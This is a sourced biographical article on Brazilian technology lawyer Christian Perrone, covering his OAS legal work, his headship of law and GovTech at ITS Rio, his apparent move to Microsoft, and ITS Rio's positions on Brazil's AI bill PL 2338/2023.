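# Christian Perrone: legal career and work on Brazilian digital policy

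## Legal training and work for inter-American institutions

Christian Perrone is a Brazilian lawyer who works on the regulation of technology. Before that, he worked on international law and human rights for three institutions of the Organization of American States (OAS), the regional body for the countries of the Americas. He later became head of the law and GovTech areas of the Institute for Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio). GovTech is governments' use of digital technology to run services and make decisions.

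ITS Rio is a research institute on technology, law and public policy. Its *Professores*, the May 2020 faculty list of a postgraduate course it runs with the State University of Rio de Janeiro (UERJ), names law professors Ronaldo Lemos, Carlos Affonso Souza and Sérgio Branco as co-founders of the institute.

Two Brazilian statutes provide the legal background to the institute's field. The Marco Civil da Internet, which Congress passed in 2014, sets out the rights of internet users and the duties of the companies that serve them. It protects privacy, requires network operators to treat traffic equally, and defines when platforms are liable for what their users post. The general data protection law (LGPD), passed in 2018, lists the legal grounds on which companies and public bodies may handle personal data and gives people rights over that data, such as the right to see it and have it corrected.

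### Degrees and research abroad

Public information about Perrone's training comes from short biographies that institutions publish for their speakers and teachers. These are closely similar, and in places identical, so they are probably versions of one text, and their agreement does little to confirm the details. BrCris' *Christian Augusto Slomp Perrone de Oliveira*, an undated profile in a Brazilian research database, gives his full name and the most complete list: a master's degree (LL.M.) in international law from the University of Cambridge, a diploma in international human rights law from the European University Institute (EUI) in Italy, Fulbright research at Georgetown University in Washington, and a doctorate from UERJ.

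That list and the others omit his first law degree. He must have one, since Brazil requires it for legal practice and ITS Rio describes him as a practising lawyer. The short biographies start at Cambridge and give no year for the LL.M. or the diploma. Brazilian academics normally record their degrees in Lattes, the national database of academic CVs.

Perrone's EUI diploma probably comes from a short summer course in human rights law, although no biography names the programme. The EUI is best known for its doctorates, but its Academy of European Law runs this summer course, and participants can earn a diploma. The name of Perrone's award fits the course much better than a degree. ITS Rio's 2020 faculty list also suggests this, since it describes another teacher, Mario Viola, as a doctor of law from the EUI and Perrone only as "diplomado", a holder of a diploma.

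Perrone held an award from the Fulbright programme, the US government's main academic exchange scheme, at Georgetown's law school. The Datasphere Initiative, a data governance network that made him a fellow, links his research to international regulation and technology in its profile *Christian Perrone*. His biography already listed the award in May 2020, before he had finished his doctorate, so he most likely held it for a research stay during the doctorate, but the biographies don't give its dates.

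Perrone earned his doctorate between May 2020, when ITS Rio listed him as a doctoral candidate in international law and digital law, and December 2022. By then, ITS Rio's *Professores convidados*, a later list for the same course, described him as a doctor "com foco em regulação internacional e tecnologia" (with a focus on international regulation and technology). The Datasphere Initiative still lists him as a candidate on a page with a 2024 copyright line, but that biography looks outdated.

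The biographies give the field of Perrone's thesis but not its title, argument or conclusion. International law and digital law overlap when, for example, a company in one country stores data about people in a second country on servers in a third, and someone has to decide whose rules apply and who can enforce them. The thesis may have dealt with this problem or a different one.

### The human rights commission and court

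Perrone also worked for the inter-American system's two human rights bodies, the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights. His biographies describe him as a "human rights specialist" at both. The two bodies handle complaints that a state has violated someone's rights. A person who has found no remedy in the courts at home first petitions the Commission, in Washington. After examining the petition, the Commission can recommend that the state make amends, and it can refer the case to the Court, in San José, Costa Rica, if the state has accepted the Court's jurisdiction. Individuals cannot bring a case to the Court themselves.

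The Commission (IACHR) dates from 1959 and has seven members, who act independently of their governments. The OAS General Assembly elects them for four-year terms, and they can be re-elected once. An Executive Secretariat gives them legal and administrative support.

The *Annual Report 2016* (2017) of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights lists the Court's three functions as deciding contentious cases, ordering provisional measures and giving advisory opinions. Contentious cases end in a judgment for or against a state. Provisional measures are urgent orders to protect people in danger while a case is pending. Advisory opinions answer general questions about what human rights treaties require. The Court issued 21 judgments in 2016, and cases took 20 months on average, down from 24 in 2014.

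"Specialist" describes a staff role, not a commissioner or judge. At the Commission it most naturally suggests a lawyer in the Executive Secretariat, though a consultant or visiting fellow might also use the word. The biographies mention no cases or dates, so it is unclear whether he did this work before or after his time at the third OAS institution, the Inter-American Juridical Committee.

### On the staff of the Juridical Committee

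The Juridical Committee is the only employer from this period for which dated records exist. Foreign ministers gave it its present form and its seat in Rio de Janeiro in 1942, before the OAS Charter of 1948. It advises the OAS on legal questions, promotes the development and codification of international law, and studies whether countries in the region could make their laws more uniform. It does not hear cases. Its eleven members are jurists from OAS member states, and they normally meet twice a year.

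The committee usually starts work at the request of the General Assembly, although it can also choose its own topics. One or two members act as rapporteurs and draft a study. The other members criticise the draft in session and send it back, sometimes over several years, until the committee adopts a text and passes it to the Assembly.

The study of sexual orientation and gender identity, already under way when Perrone arrived, shows how slow this can be. The Assembly asked for it in June 2011. The two rapporteurs presented separate papers in August 2012, and in March 2013 other members wanted more on national laws and European case law. The committee adopted one report in 2013 and another in 2014. Its Haitian member, Gélin Imanès Collot, wrote a dissent to the second.

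Staff lawyers support the members in this. In 2012, for example, early in the same study and before Perrone's name appears, one rapporteur, Freddy Castillo Castellanos, asked the secretariat to send him any cases that the Commission and the Court had already settled.

The Inter-American Juridical Committee's annual reports list the staff who supported each year's sessions, so they can be used to roughly date Perrone's work there. The Committee's *Informe anual del Comité Jurídico Interamericano* (2014), which covers 2013, does not list him among the staff at the March session but lists him as "Oficial Jurídico", or legal officer, at the August session. The next year's report (Inter-American Juridical Committee, 2014) lists him in the same role in March and August 2014, once under the long form of his name, which confirms that he is the same man.

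Perrone's documented service runs from August 2013 to August 2014, and he appears to have left before March 2017. The Inter-American Juridical Committee's *Informe anual del Comité Jurídico Interamericano a la Asamblea General* (2017) does not list him at either of that year's sessions, though it does list Maria Lúcia Iecker Vieira and Maria C. de Souza Gomes, the two secretariat colleagues who appeared with him in earlier lists. His absence is weaker evidence than a listing would be, because staff members can miss sessions.

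BrCris, ITS Rio and the Datasphere Initiative all describe Perrone as a former Secretary of the committee, but the formal position seems to have belonged to Dante Negro. The OAS, in *Inter-American Juridical Committee*, identifies its Department of International Law as the committee's technical secretariat. Negro has directed the department since 2006, and the undated profile *Dante Maurício Negro Alvarado* gives his title as Technical Secretary. He attended all the sessions at which Perrone appears as legal officer.

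Perrone may have received the title "Secretary" after August 2014, or it may be a loose name for the job he already had. Of the three people the committee listed from its own secretariat in August 2013 and August 2014, he was the only one with a legal title, and people in Rio could easily have called him the committee's secretary. "Legal officer" is the safer description for 2013 and 2014 because the dated reports support it.

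On either reading, Perrone was not one of the committee's eleven jurists. The General Assembly elects them for four-year terms, and only they vote on resolutions. The Brazilian member in those years was the diplomat João Clemente Baena Soares, who chaired the committee until August 2014. A legal officer works for the members, so the committee's reports are not evidence of Perrone's own opinions.

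### Data protection at the committee

According to the Datasphere Initiative, Perrone worked closely with the committee's rapporteur on privacy and data protection. It does not name the rapporteur, but the only candidate based on the dates is David P. Stewart, the member from the United States, who was responsible for that topic at every session where Perrone is recorded as present.

The topic reached the committee just before Perrone's first listed session. In June 2013 the General Assembly asked for a model law on access to public information and the protection of personal data. These aims can conflict, because access laws let citizens see what the state holds, while data protection laws limit who may see what an organisation holds about a person. In August 2013 the committee put both on its next agenda under Stewart, and in March 2014 it shortened the item to "Protection of personal data".

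This was one of nine items on the committee's March 2014 agenda, which also included state immunity, migration, drug regulation and corporate responsibility for human rights. Stewart was also working on the only other item that had much to do with technology, rules for electronic warehouse receipts. These are digital versions of the documents that farmers get for stored crops and can pledge against loans.

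Stewart's main choice was between writing a model law, which a parliament can enact with few changes, and writing guidelines, which state what a law should achieve and leave the drafting to each country. He had this choice because in June 2014 the Assembly asked for proposals on the various ways of regulating personal data. Stewart consulted experts from government, universities, business and non-governmental organisations. According to IAPP's *OAS committee adopts report on personal data protection*, a notice from an association of privacy professionals, he decided that proposed legislative guidelines would be more productive than trying to agree on the exact wording of a law. Guidelines made sense for a region where some states already had data protection laws and others, including Brazil, had no general one.

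The finished report was about 23 pages long. Mondaq's *Inter-American Juridical Committee adopts a report on personal data protection* explains that the report's principles follow the guidelines of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Member states may decide how to implement the principles. The OECD guidelines date from 1980, and many national laws derive from them. Among other things, the guidelines require an organisation to collect only data it may lawfully have, state its purpose when it collects the data, keep to that purpose, keep the data accurate and secure, and let people see and challenge what it holds about them. Much of the LGPD is based on the same ideas.

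Mondaq dates the report to March but gives no year. Because the Assembly made its request in June 2014, the earliest possible date is March 2015, and the committee had scheduled a session for 23 to 27 March that year. The last session at which Perrone is on record was seven months earlier. He was therefore on the staff while Stewart's project took shape, but it is unclear whether he was still there when the committee adopted the result. His contribution cannot be identified because the committee credits its studies to rapporteurs, not to the staff who help them.

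Even so, this work in Rio is his earliest dated involvement with data regulation. The Marco Civil became law in April 2014, between the two committee sessions he attended that year, and Brazil's general data protection law, the LGPD, followed four years later. By May 2020 he was a senior researcher at ITS Rio and was writing a doctorate combining international and digital law. The biographies don't explain why he changed fields.

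## From researcher to head of law and GovTech at ITS Rio

Perrone was a senior researcher at ITS Rio in May 2020 and headed two of its areas by December 2022. He has probably since left. A seminar programme from August 2025 lists a Christian Perrone as director of government affairs at Microsoft, and by April 2026 ITS Rio named another lawyer, João Archegas, as its coordinator for law and technology.

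### The promotion

The biographies don't give the date Perrone joined the institute. In May 2020 ITS Rio described Mario Viola as coordinator of its law and technology projects. The December 2022 list of lecturers names Perrone as head and doesn't include Viola, so Perrone may have succeeded him, but the headship could also have been a new post.

The Datasphere Initiative's fellow profile describes Perrone as head of both teams and still a doctoral candidate. If both were true at the time of writing, ITS Rio promoted him before he finished his doctorate, and so before December 2022.

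Sources give different names for his area at ITS Rio. In December 2022 the institute called him head of "Direitos e GovTech" (rights and GovTech). The Datasphere Initiative uses "Rights and Technology and GovTech", and BrCris uses "Law Technology and GovTech". These are almost certainly the same two areas. Most of the difference comes from the similar Portuguese words "direito" (law) and "direitos" (rights). The institute's English name for the first area is Law and Technology.

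### What the two areas work on

The law area deals with the rules for personal data, online speech and, increasingly, AI. These rules changed a good deal while Perrone was rising through the institute. Most of the LGPD took effect in September 2020, and its penalties followed in August 2021. Companies and public bodies that had put off dealing with the law now needed to know what it required of them.

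The list that includes Perrone also names others who worked on these subjects in 2022. According to ITS Rio, Archegas was then a senior researcher and ran ModeraLab, its laboratory on content moderation (deciding which posts a platform removes or restricts) and "digital constitutionalism". Digital constitutionalism is the idea that limits on state power, such as the duty to give reasons and hear an appeal, should in some form also apply to large platforms. Janaina Costa, another senior researcher in law and technology, worked on public policy and human rights and helped organise a summit on responsible AI. Perrone's title suggests that he supervised at least some of this work, though the list does not show who reported to whom.

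ITS Rio was working on GovTech before the earliest dated record of Perrone there. Its *Governo e Tecnologia* (2018) is a collection of reference material on digital public services, prepared with BrazilLAB, an organisation that helps start-ups work with government. The introduction argues that governments are quickly turning into technology platforms and uses Estonia and India as its foreign examples.

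A government that works as a platform builds a few shared systems and lets its agencies run many services on top of them. Estonia gives residents a digital identity they can use to log in to public services and sign documents. Its agencies also exchange records over a common network, so people don't have to give each agency the same information. India's equivalent of the digital identity is Aadhaar, a 12-digit number that more than a billion people have and that is tied to their fingerprints and iris scans.

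This saves agencies from building the same thing repeatedly, but it also means a fault in one system can spread to every service that depends on it. In India, for example, some people have been unable to collect food rations because a scanner failed to match their fingerprints. A shared identity system also makes it easier for the state to connect records it collected for unrelated reasons.

These problems are as much legal as technical, which is a good reason to put one person in charge of both areas. Under the LGPD, a Brazilian public body can often use personal data without consent if it needs the data to carry out a public policy. It must still have a public purpose and tell people what it is doing with their data. The law also restricts public bodies from passing their data to private companies, with some exceptions. A start-up that wants to build a service for a city government therefore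 has to establish early which records it will see and on what legal basis.

Perrone's personal contribution is much harder to establish than his title, because the biographies name no project he led and no report or article he wrote. The head of an area may write its reports, edit them or only approve them, so his post alone is not enough to credit him with the institute's publications from those years.

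### Teaching and consultancy

Perrone also taught on the digital law course that ITS Rio runs with UERJ and CEPED, a centre for legal education at the university. The course is a specialisation, a Brazilian qualification for people who already have a degree, and is separate from the master's and doctoral track. By 2021 the partners offered it online.

ITS Rio listed him as one of 26 teachers in May 2020. The group included a public prosecutor, criminal lawyers, a computer engineer and Márlon Reis, one of the people behind the Ficha Limpa law, which bars candidates with certain convictions from elections. By December 2022 the teachers also included the head of the technology division at Brazil's data protection authority (ANPD) and Clara Langevin, who co-wrote a guide to how governments should buy AI.

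The 2022 list has Perrone under guest lecturers. ITS Rio uses the same heading for its executive director, Fabro Steibel, and its co-founder Carlos Affonso Souza, so it doesn't mean that Perrone had become an outsider to the course. Neither list includes the subject he taught. It may have been data protection or the international side of internet regulation, either of which would have suited his background.

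At least two people on the 2022 list were also studying for the qualification: Costa, his colleague at the institute, and Denise Francoski, an appeal court judge who was responsible for data protection across the state courts of Santa Catarina. Courts hold large amounts of sensitive personal data and rule on how others use it, so a course like this can influence practice even if its teachers publish little.

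Alongside his work at the institute, Perrone was a practising lawyer and a public policy consultant. Both roles are listed in May 2020 and again in December 2022, so he kept up the outside work after his promotion. None of the biographies names a client or a funder, so it is unclear whether he advised companies, public bodies or international organisations, or whether his clients had a stake in the questions his areas studied. Such arrangements are common among technology lawyers, but knowing who the clients were would help readers weigh his policy views from those years.

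### The Datasphere fellowship

Perrone became a fellow of the Datasphere Initiative between May 2020 and December 2022, judging by his biographies from those dates. The organisation uses "datasphere" to mean all the world's data, together with the people and rules that interact with it. Its senior fellows include Miriam Wimmer, who has served as a director of the ANPD.

In his profile, Perrone tells the Datasphere Initiative that a layer of data flows lies behind everything people do, and asks, "What if data were people: would data be treated in the same way?"

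The question makes most sense coming from a human rights lawyer. Data protection law starts from the person the data describes, while businesses often talk about data as a resource to collect and trade. In February 2022, Brazil added the protection of personal data to the fundamental rights in its constitution. There is at least a case that a hospital, which may not do whatever it likes with a patient, should also face limits on how it uses the patient's records.

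A person who moves from Brazil to Portugal keeps their human rights, because Portugal owes duties to everyone on its territory, but a Brazilian's data can end up in a country that offers it very little protection. The LGPD is meant to address this by allowing transfers abroad only on certain grounds, for example when the receiving country has adequate protection or the sender has put suitable safeguards in a contract.

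The idea is hard to apply literally because the same data can be in many places at once, and one record can concern several people, as a genetic test does for a whole family. Deleting data is also different from harming a person. The person concerned often wants the data deleted, and a rule that protected it for its own sake would get in their way. The question is more useful as a prompt to look for the people behind a dataset than as a proposal for a legal status, and a one-line remark in a fellow's profile was probably meant only as such a prompt.

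### The move to Microsoft

The evidence for Perrone's current job is a single speaker listing. *AI Governance Pathways* (2025) announces a closed-door seminar that the Brazilian Center for International Relations (CEBRI), a think tank, held on 29 August 2025. It lists "Christian Perrone, Director of Government Affairs at Microsoft" as a speaker on transparency, accountability and reducing the risks of AI systems.

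The programme has no biography of him, so he can be identified only by his name and field. He is very likely the same man, because the name is not common and a Brazilian lawyer who had run both a technology law team and a GovTech team would be an obvious candidate for such a job.

ITS Rio's pages are consistent with Perrone having left. In April 2026 the institute still listed him on its people page, but that page includes visiting fellows as well as staff and gave no post for him. The opening of his entry matched his December 2022 biography word for word, which suggests that nobody had updated it. The same page listed Archegas as coordinator for law and technology. In March 2026 the institute's home page listed four research areas: Rethinking Innovation; Education; Democracy and Technology; and Law and Technology. GovTech was no longer one of them, although the institute may have continued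 the work under another heading.

Perrone therefore seems to have left the headship between December 2022, when the last dated biography giving him that title appeared, and August 2025. He may have kept some tie to the institute, but running two of its areas while representing Microsoft would be hard because of the workload and the potential conflict of interest. The seminar is the most recent dated evidence of where he works, so he could have changed jobs again by late 2026.

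A director of government affairs presents a company's position to ministries, legislators and regulators, and tells the company what they plan to do. The subjects overlap heavily with those of his earlier work, because Microsoft supplies the GovTech market by selling cloud computing and AI to public bodies, and Brazilian data protection law applies to its services.

At ITS Rio, Perrone took part in the debate from a research institute while also consulting privately, but he now works for Microsoft, which has a direct commercial interest in how Brazil regulates AI. CEBRI's seminar programme lists Google's public policy manager, Luiz Moncau, on the panel before Perrone's, with an adviser to the finance minister and an official from the ANPD. Perrone's own panel included Juliano Maranhão, a law professor at the University of São Paulo, and Renee Cummings of the University of Virginia. The programme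 does not record what any of them said.

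## Positions on Brazil's AI bill and digital regulation

Perrone seems to have said little under his own name about PL 2338/2023, the bill for a general Brazilian law on AI. The best evidence of his part in the debate is *Contribuição para tomada de subsídios* (2022), an email he sent to the Senate with a submission from ITS Rio attached, almost eleven months before the bill existed. ITS Rio's *Nota Técnica substituto PL 2.338/2023* (2024) deals with the bill itself but names no author, so it shows the institute's position, not necessarily his.

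### The bill

The bill began as a draft by a commission of legal experts, which the Senate formed in February 2022 to replace three earlier AI bills with one text. According to *The road to regulation of artificial intelligence*, the commission discussed the subject with civil society representatives and numerous experts. Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced the resulting bill on 3 May 2023, the date given in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*Brazil Federal Senate Bill of Law No. 2338, of 2023*, 2023).

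On 24 April 2024 the bill's rapporteur, Senator Eduardo Gomes, proposed a substitute text that rewrote the whole bill. The Senate's temporary AI committee approved a later version on 5 December, according to Zanatta and Rielli's *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* (2024), and the full Senate passed it on 10 December. By then senators had proposed almost 200 amendments, according to Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024).

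The bill then went to the Chamber of Deputies. If the deputies change it, it must go back to the Senate, so both houses have a reason to agree on a text first. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, said that the deputies were still drafting and that progress depended on talks with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). A month later, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that the vote would wait until after the October elections. Aguinaldo Ribeiro was still the Chamber's rapporteur on 25 August, according to PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026). There is no sign of a vote since then, so the bill was probably still in the Chamber in early December 2026.

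The bill sorts uses of AI into risk tiers. It would ban uses that pose an excessive risk, attach extra duties to high-risk ones, and let people contest automated decisions. A coordinating authority would share oversight with the regulators of particular sectors. In *Opinião legal sobre a coordenação regulatória no PL 2.338*, a legal opinion for the research and advocacy group Data Privacy Brasil, Palma (2025) explains that the coordinating authority would mainly write general rules to give the system a minimum of uniformity, and would also act as the residual regulator.

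### The submission Perrone sent in 2022

Perrone emailed the submission to the commission of jurists on 10 June 2022 as head of law and GovTech. ITS Rio prepared the text with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and an internet research centre at BI Norwegian Business School. The covering message uses "we" throughout and closes with the institute's name. Perrone may have drafted the text, but he is named only as the sender.

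ITS Rio's first concern was the definition of AI. Because AI is a group of technologies, a single legal definition can be so broad that it covers ordinary automation or so narrow that it misses systems the law should cover. The institute liked the European Commission's draft AI law, which paired a short definition with a separate list that officials could update more easily. The EU later dropped that list from its AI Act.

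The institute also wanted the law to regulate the effects of AI rather than the technology. Many existing rules already deal with similar effects, so it thought the bill should focus on what is unique to AI. For example, a bank that unlawfully refuses someone credit may break the same consumer law whether a clerk or a program made the decision.

ITS Rio supported regulating AI by tiers of risk. It compared a chatbot, which can do some harm, with live facial recognition in public places, which can do much more. It argued that the EU's tiered approach might be the best way to both protect rights and encourage innovation, because restrictions would grow in proportion to the risk, up to a ban in some cases.

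Perrone's own thinking is clearest in the submission's recommendations for Brazil. ITS Rio observed that many countries consider non-discrimination and diversity when they regulate AI's impacts. It wanted Brazil to consider social and economic progress too, and inclusion where public services use AI. The submission cites a 2021 book chapter by Perrone and Fabro Steibel, the institute's executive director. They mapped AI's risks of discrimination and exclusion and discussed how governments and companies could avoid deepening old prejudices and inequality. Exclusion is a wider problem than discrimination, because a benefits app may treat all its users alike and still shut out people who have no smartphone.

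On data protection, the submission Perrone sent asks the jurists to consider both the data used to train a system and the data it handles in use. It also supports "contextual" transparency, which means fitting the information to the person who needs it. For example, someone who has lost a benefit needs reasons she can challenge, while an auditor may need the model's data and criteria. The submission does not address platforms' liability for users' posts.

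Its last topic is the regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which a regulator lets firms test a product under adapted rules. ITS Rio wanted regulators to run these trials together, because one AI product can fall under several regulators, and it wanted room for trials across borders. It drew on a sandbox report by the Datasphere Initiative, the network behind Perrone's fellowship. The institute asked only that the law recognise and support sandboxes, and did not think the law had to regulate them directly at this stage.

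### ITS Rio's change of position on risk tiers

By May 2024 the institute had come to oppose the tiers. It finished its technical note on 8 May, two weeks after Gomes published the substitute text, and sent the note to Gomes's office. Perrone may have left by then, and his part in the change, if any, is unknown.

ITS Rio's first complaint was that Congress, though it had held hearings and accepted written notes, had heard from too narrow a range of people and had not formally explained which proposals it accepted and why. Brazil's central bank gives such explanations in its own consultations. The institute asked for a calendar of further consultations using various methods, and pointed to the broad consultations behind the Marco Civil and the LGPD. Steibel had already called AI regulation in Brazil rushed in an article that the 2022 submission cites. Two weeks is short for a rewritten bill,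 but the criticism is less convincing for the process as a whole, which by then had lasted more than two years.

ITS Rio also proposed rebuilding the text around competition, risk control and support for innovation. It thought the substitute neglected competition and jobs. Large technology companies were buying or taking control of new entrants, and the institute feared that the AI market would become concentrated, as other digital markets had. It took its analysis from the UK's competition authority, which had warned that companies could withhold critical inputs for AI models, use their market position to limit customers' choices, or entrench their power through partnerships. ITS Rio wanted faster procedures for antitrust agencies, tools to monitor AI markets, and retraining for workers whose jobs would change.

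In its most radical proposal, the institute asked the Senate to abandon risk tiers fixed in advance. Evidence from regular reviews of how each sector uses AI would instead determine the risk grades and the duties attached to them. Lawmakers could still ban a use or class it as high-risk, but only after an impact analysis had established how likely and how serious the harm was. ITS Rio saw no sign that anyone had done such an analysis for the substitute bill.

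The institute said the tiers had become more fragmented with each revision. The substitute combined at least three ways of determining risk, which could conflict: the features of a use, its area, and a company's position in the supply chain. Uses outside the top tiers fell into a residual category that still carried more than 20 obligations, whereas the EU had measures to encourage limited-risk and low-risk uses. The institute also cited Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts, which audits the federal government and had warned that the main AI bills could endanger innovation.

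ITS Rio cited an EU estimate that high-risk uses of AI would consume 4 to 5 per cent of the available investment. Large companies can spread such a cost over many customers, so a start-up might sell itself to one of them instead of growing. This is plausible, but the estimate covers only high-risk uses, so it does not show that the Brazilian text's duties on all other uses would be expensive, which was the institute's particular complaint.

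ITS Rio also disputed the substitute's research exemption, which covered testing, development and research only if the system did not reach the market. The institute wanted to exempt marketed systems too, provided their purpose remained purely scientific, and presented this as the European approach. The EU exempts systems developed and put into service solely for research, but its exemption doesn't mention placing them on the market, so the institute's wording appears to go further.

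The Senate did not accept the central proposal. The bill it passed in December 2024 still classified AI systems by risk.

### What a duty to run sandboxes would change

The note's most concrete amendment is to Article 46. Under the substitute, the competent bodies "may authorise" a sandbox for organisations that apply and meet the requirements. ITS Rio proposed changing this to "must promote" and letting the bodies also set up sandboxes on their own initiative. The competent authority would have to staff and fund at least one, and small firms and start-ups that met the criteria would have priority.

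A start-up with software that looks for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays might want to sell it to public clinics. Under the substitute, it could apply to a regulator for a supervised trial, but the regulator could refuse or have no programme. Under the amendment, at least one funded programme would have to exist, and the start-up would get priority over a large company.

A company would still have no right to a place in a sandbox. A single sandbox for financial services might satisfy the funding duty without helping a medical company. Even a suitable programme may have few places, and ITS Rio itself cites the OECD's observation that limited budgets and time make sandboxes selective.

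ITS Rio's earlier paper, *Consulta Pública ANPD Sandbox Regulatório*, responds to an ANPD consultation on AI and data protection. The institute wrote it with a regulation laboratory at UERJ, probably in late 2023. In the sandbox, the ANPD could tell a company how the law applies to its product, or pause penalties for the length and scope of the trial. ITS Rio thought that suspending statutes might exceed the ANPD's powers, so it suggested focusing on regulations. Human rights obligations would apply throughout. The ANPD had proposed a programme of 18 to 24 months, and the institute suggested up to 36 for complex technologies.

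The X-ray company would benefit mainly by learning before launch which duties it has to meet. This would take up regulators' staff time, since the institute expected regular meetings with every participant. Requiring regulators to do this without giving them a budget would therefore achieve little, so the funding clause is at least as important as the change of verb. The many start-ups that never get a place would benefit only if the regulator published what it learned.

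### The case for firm duties and rights

Other groups wanted the protections in the law itself. In August 2023, Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of Brazilian digital rights organisations, set out its view of the original bill in *Nota Técnica • Projeto de Lei N° 2338/2023* (2023). The coalition argued that AI can perpetuate existing structural discrimination, and that developers should therefore have an active responsibility for transparency and diversity from the design stage.

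ITS Rio's plan to grade risks on evidence has a problem, because evidence of discrimination often comes from people who have already suffered it, and they may not know that a program made the decision. If duties begin only after a review, those people have less protection until then. ITS Rio answered that a list fixed in advance can impose duties where there is no harm, and can also leave groups unprotected because lawmakers cannot foresee every use.

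A law can deal with much of this by setting an initial list and letting regulators change it. The original bill let the competent authority update the lists of excessive-risk and high-risk systems. The division of powers that Palma describes also allows for sector expertise without relying on it entirely. This matters for uses such as software that ranks job applicants, because recruitment has no regulator comparable to those for banking or medicines. A purely sectoral system would need someone to take responsibility for such uses.

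The consumer organisation Idec (2024) commented on the same substitute on the same day as ITS Rio, but concentrated on compensation. It wanted strict and joint liability for all AI systems. Under strict liability, an injured person does not have to prove carelessness, and under joint liability she can claim the full amount from any of the companies responsible. One of Idec's reasons was that companies know more about their systems than the people those systems affect. A patient whose tuberculosis the X-ray software missed could hardly find out what had gone wrong. The rule would help her a great deal, but it could also make a small developer pay for a clinic's mistake and then try to recover the money. ITS Rio's note has no proposal on liability.

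Data Privacy Brasil answered the innovation argument in *Regulation Won't Hold Back AI Innovation in Brazil*, after a hearing of the Chamber's special committee on AI, almost certainly in June 2025. The group rejected the idea that regulation and innovation are opposed, and wrote that legal regulation cannot be the only response to the spread of AI. This position allows for strict duties alongside much of what ITS Rio wanted, such as support for research and small firms.

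The innovation argument was also popular with industry. Tech Policy Press' *Brazil's AI Law Faces Uncertain Future as Big Tech Warms to Trump* reports that Brazilian senators travelled to Washington in March 2024 and met US officials and executives from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Two of the senators later proposed dozens of amendments to weaken the bill, some in identical words. The article concludes that lobbying by the bill's opponents weakened it somewhat. There is no evidence that the trip influenced ITS Rio's note or involved Perrone, who later joined Microsoft.

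ITS Rio's position overlapped with the industry's on the burden of regulation, but the institute also called for stronger antitrust enforcement, which would have been unwelcome to the largest companies. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Brazil* (Figueira, Garrote and Zanatta, 2024) describes a large group of scholars, lawyers and civil society organisations who think that ethics codes and minimal state intervention are not enough. Like this group, ITS Rio wanted public bodies to set binding duties rather than rely on self-regulation, but it wanted them set later and sector by sector.

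### The proposed AI institute

*An AI Safety and Opportunities Institute for Brazil*, a 2025 paper from the think tank CEBRI, proposes an advisory body on AI in addition to Brazil's regulators. The design is based on AI safety institutes in other countries. The body would have independent governance and technical leadership, carry out research, develop shared methods and cooperate with institutes abroad. ITS Rio apparently worked on the proposal with CEBRI, and Microsoft apparently paid part of the cost. Perrone has links to all three organisations, but there is no evidence that he helped to write the proposal or arrange the funding.
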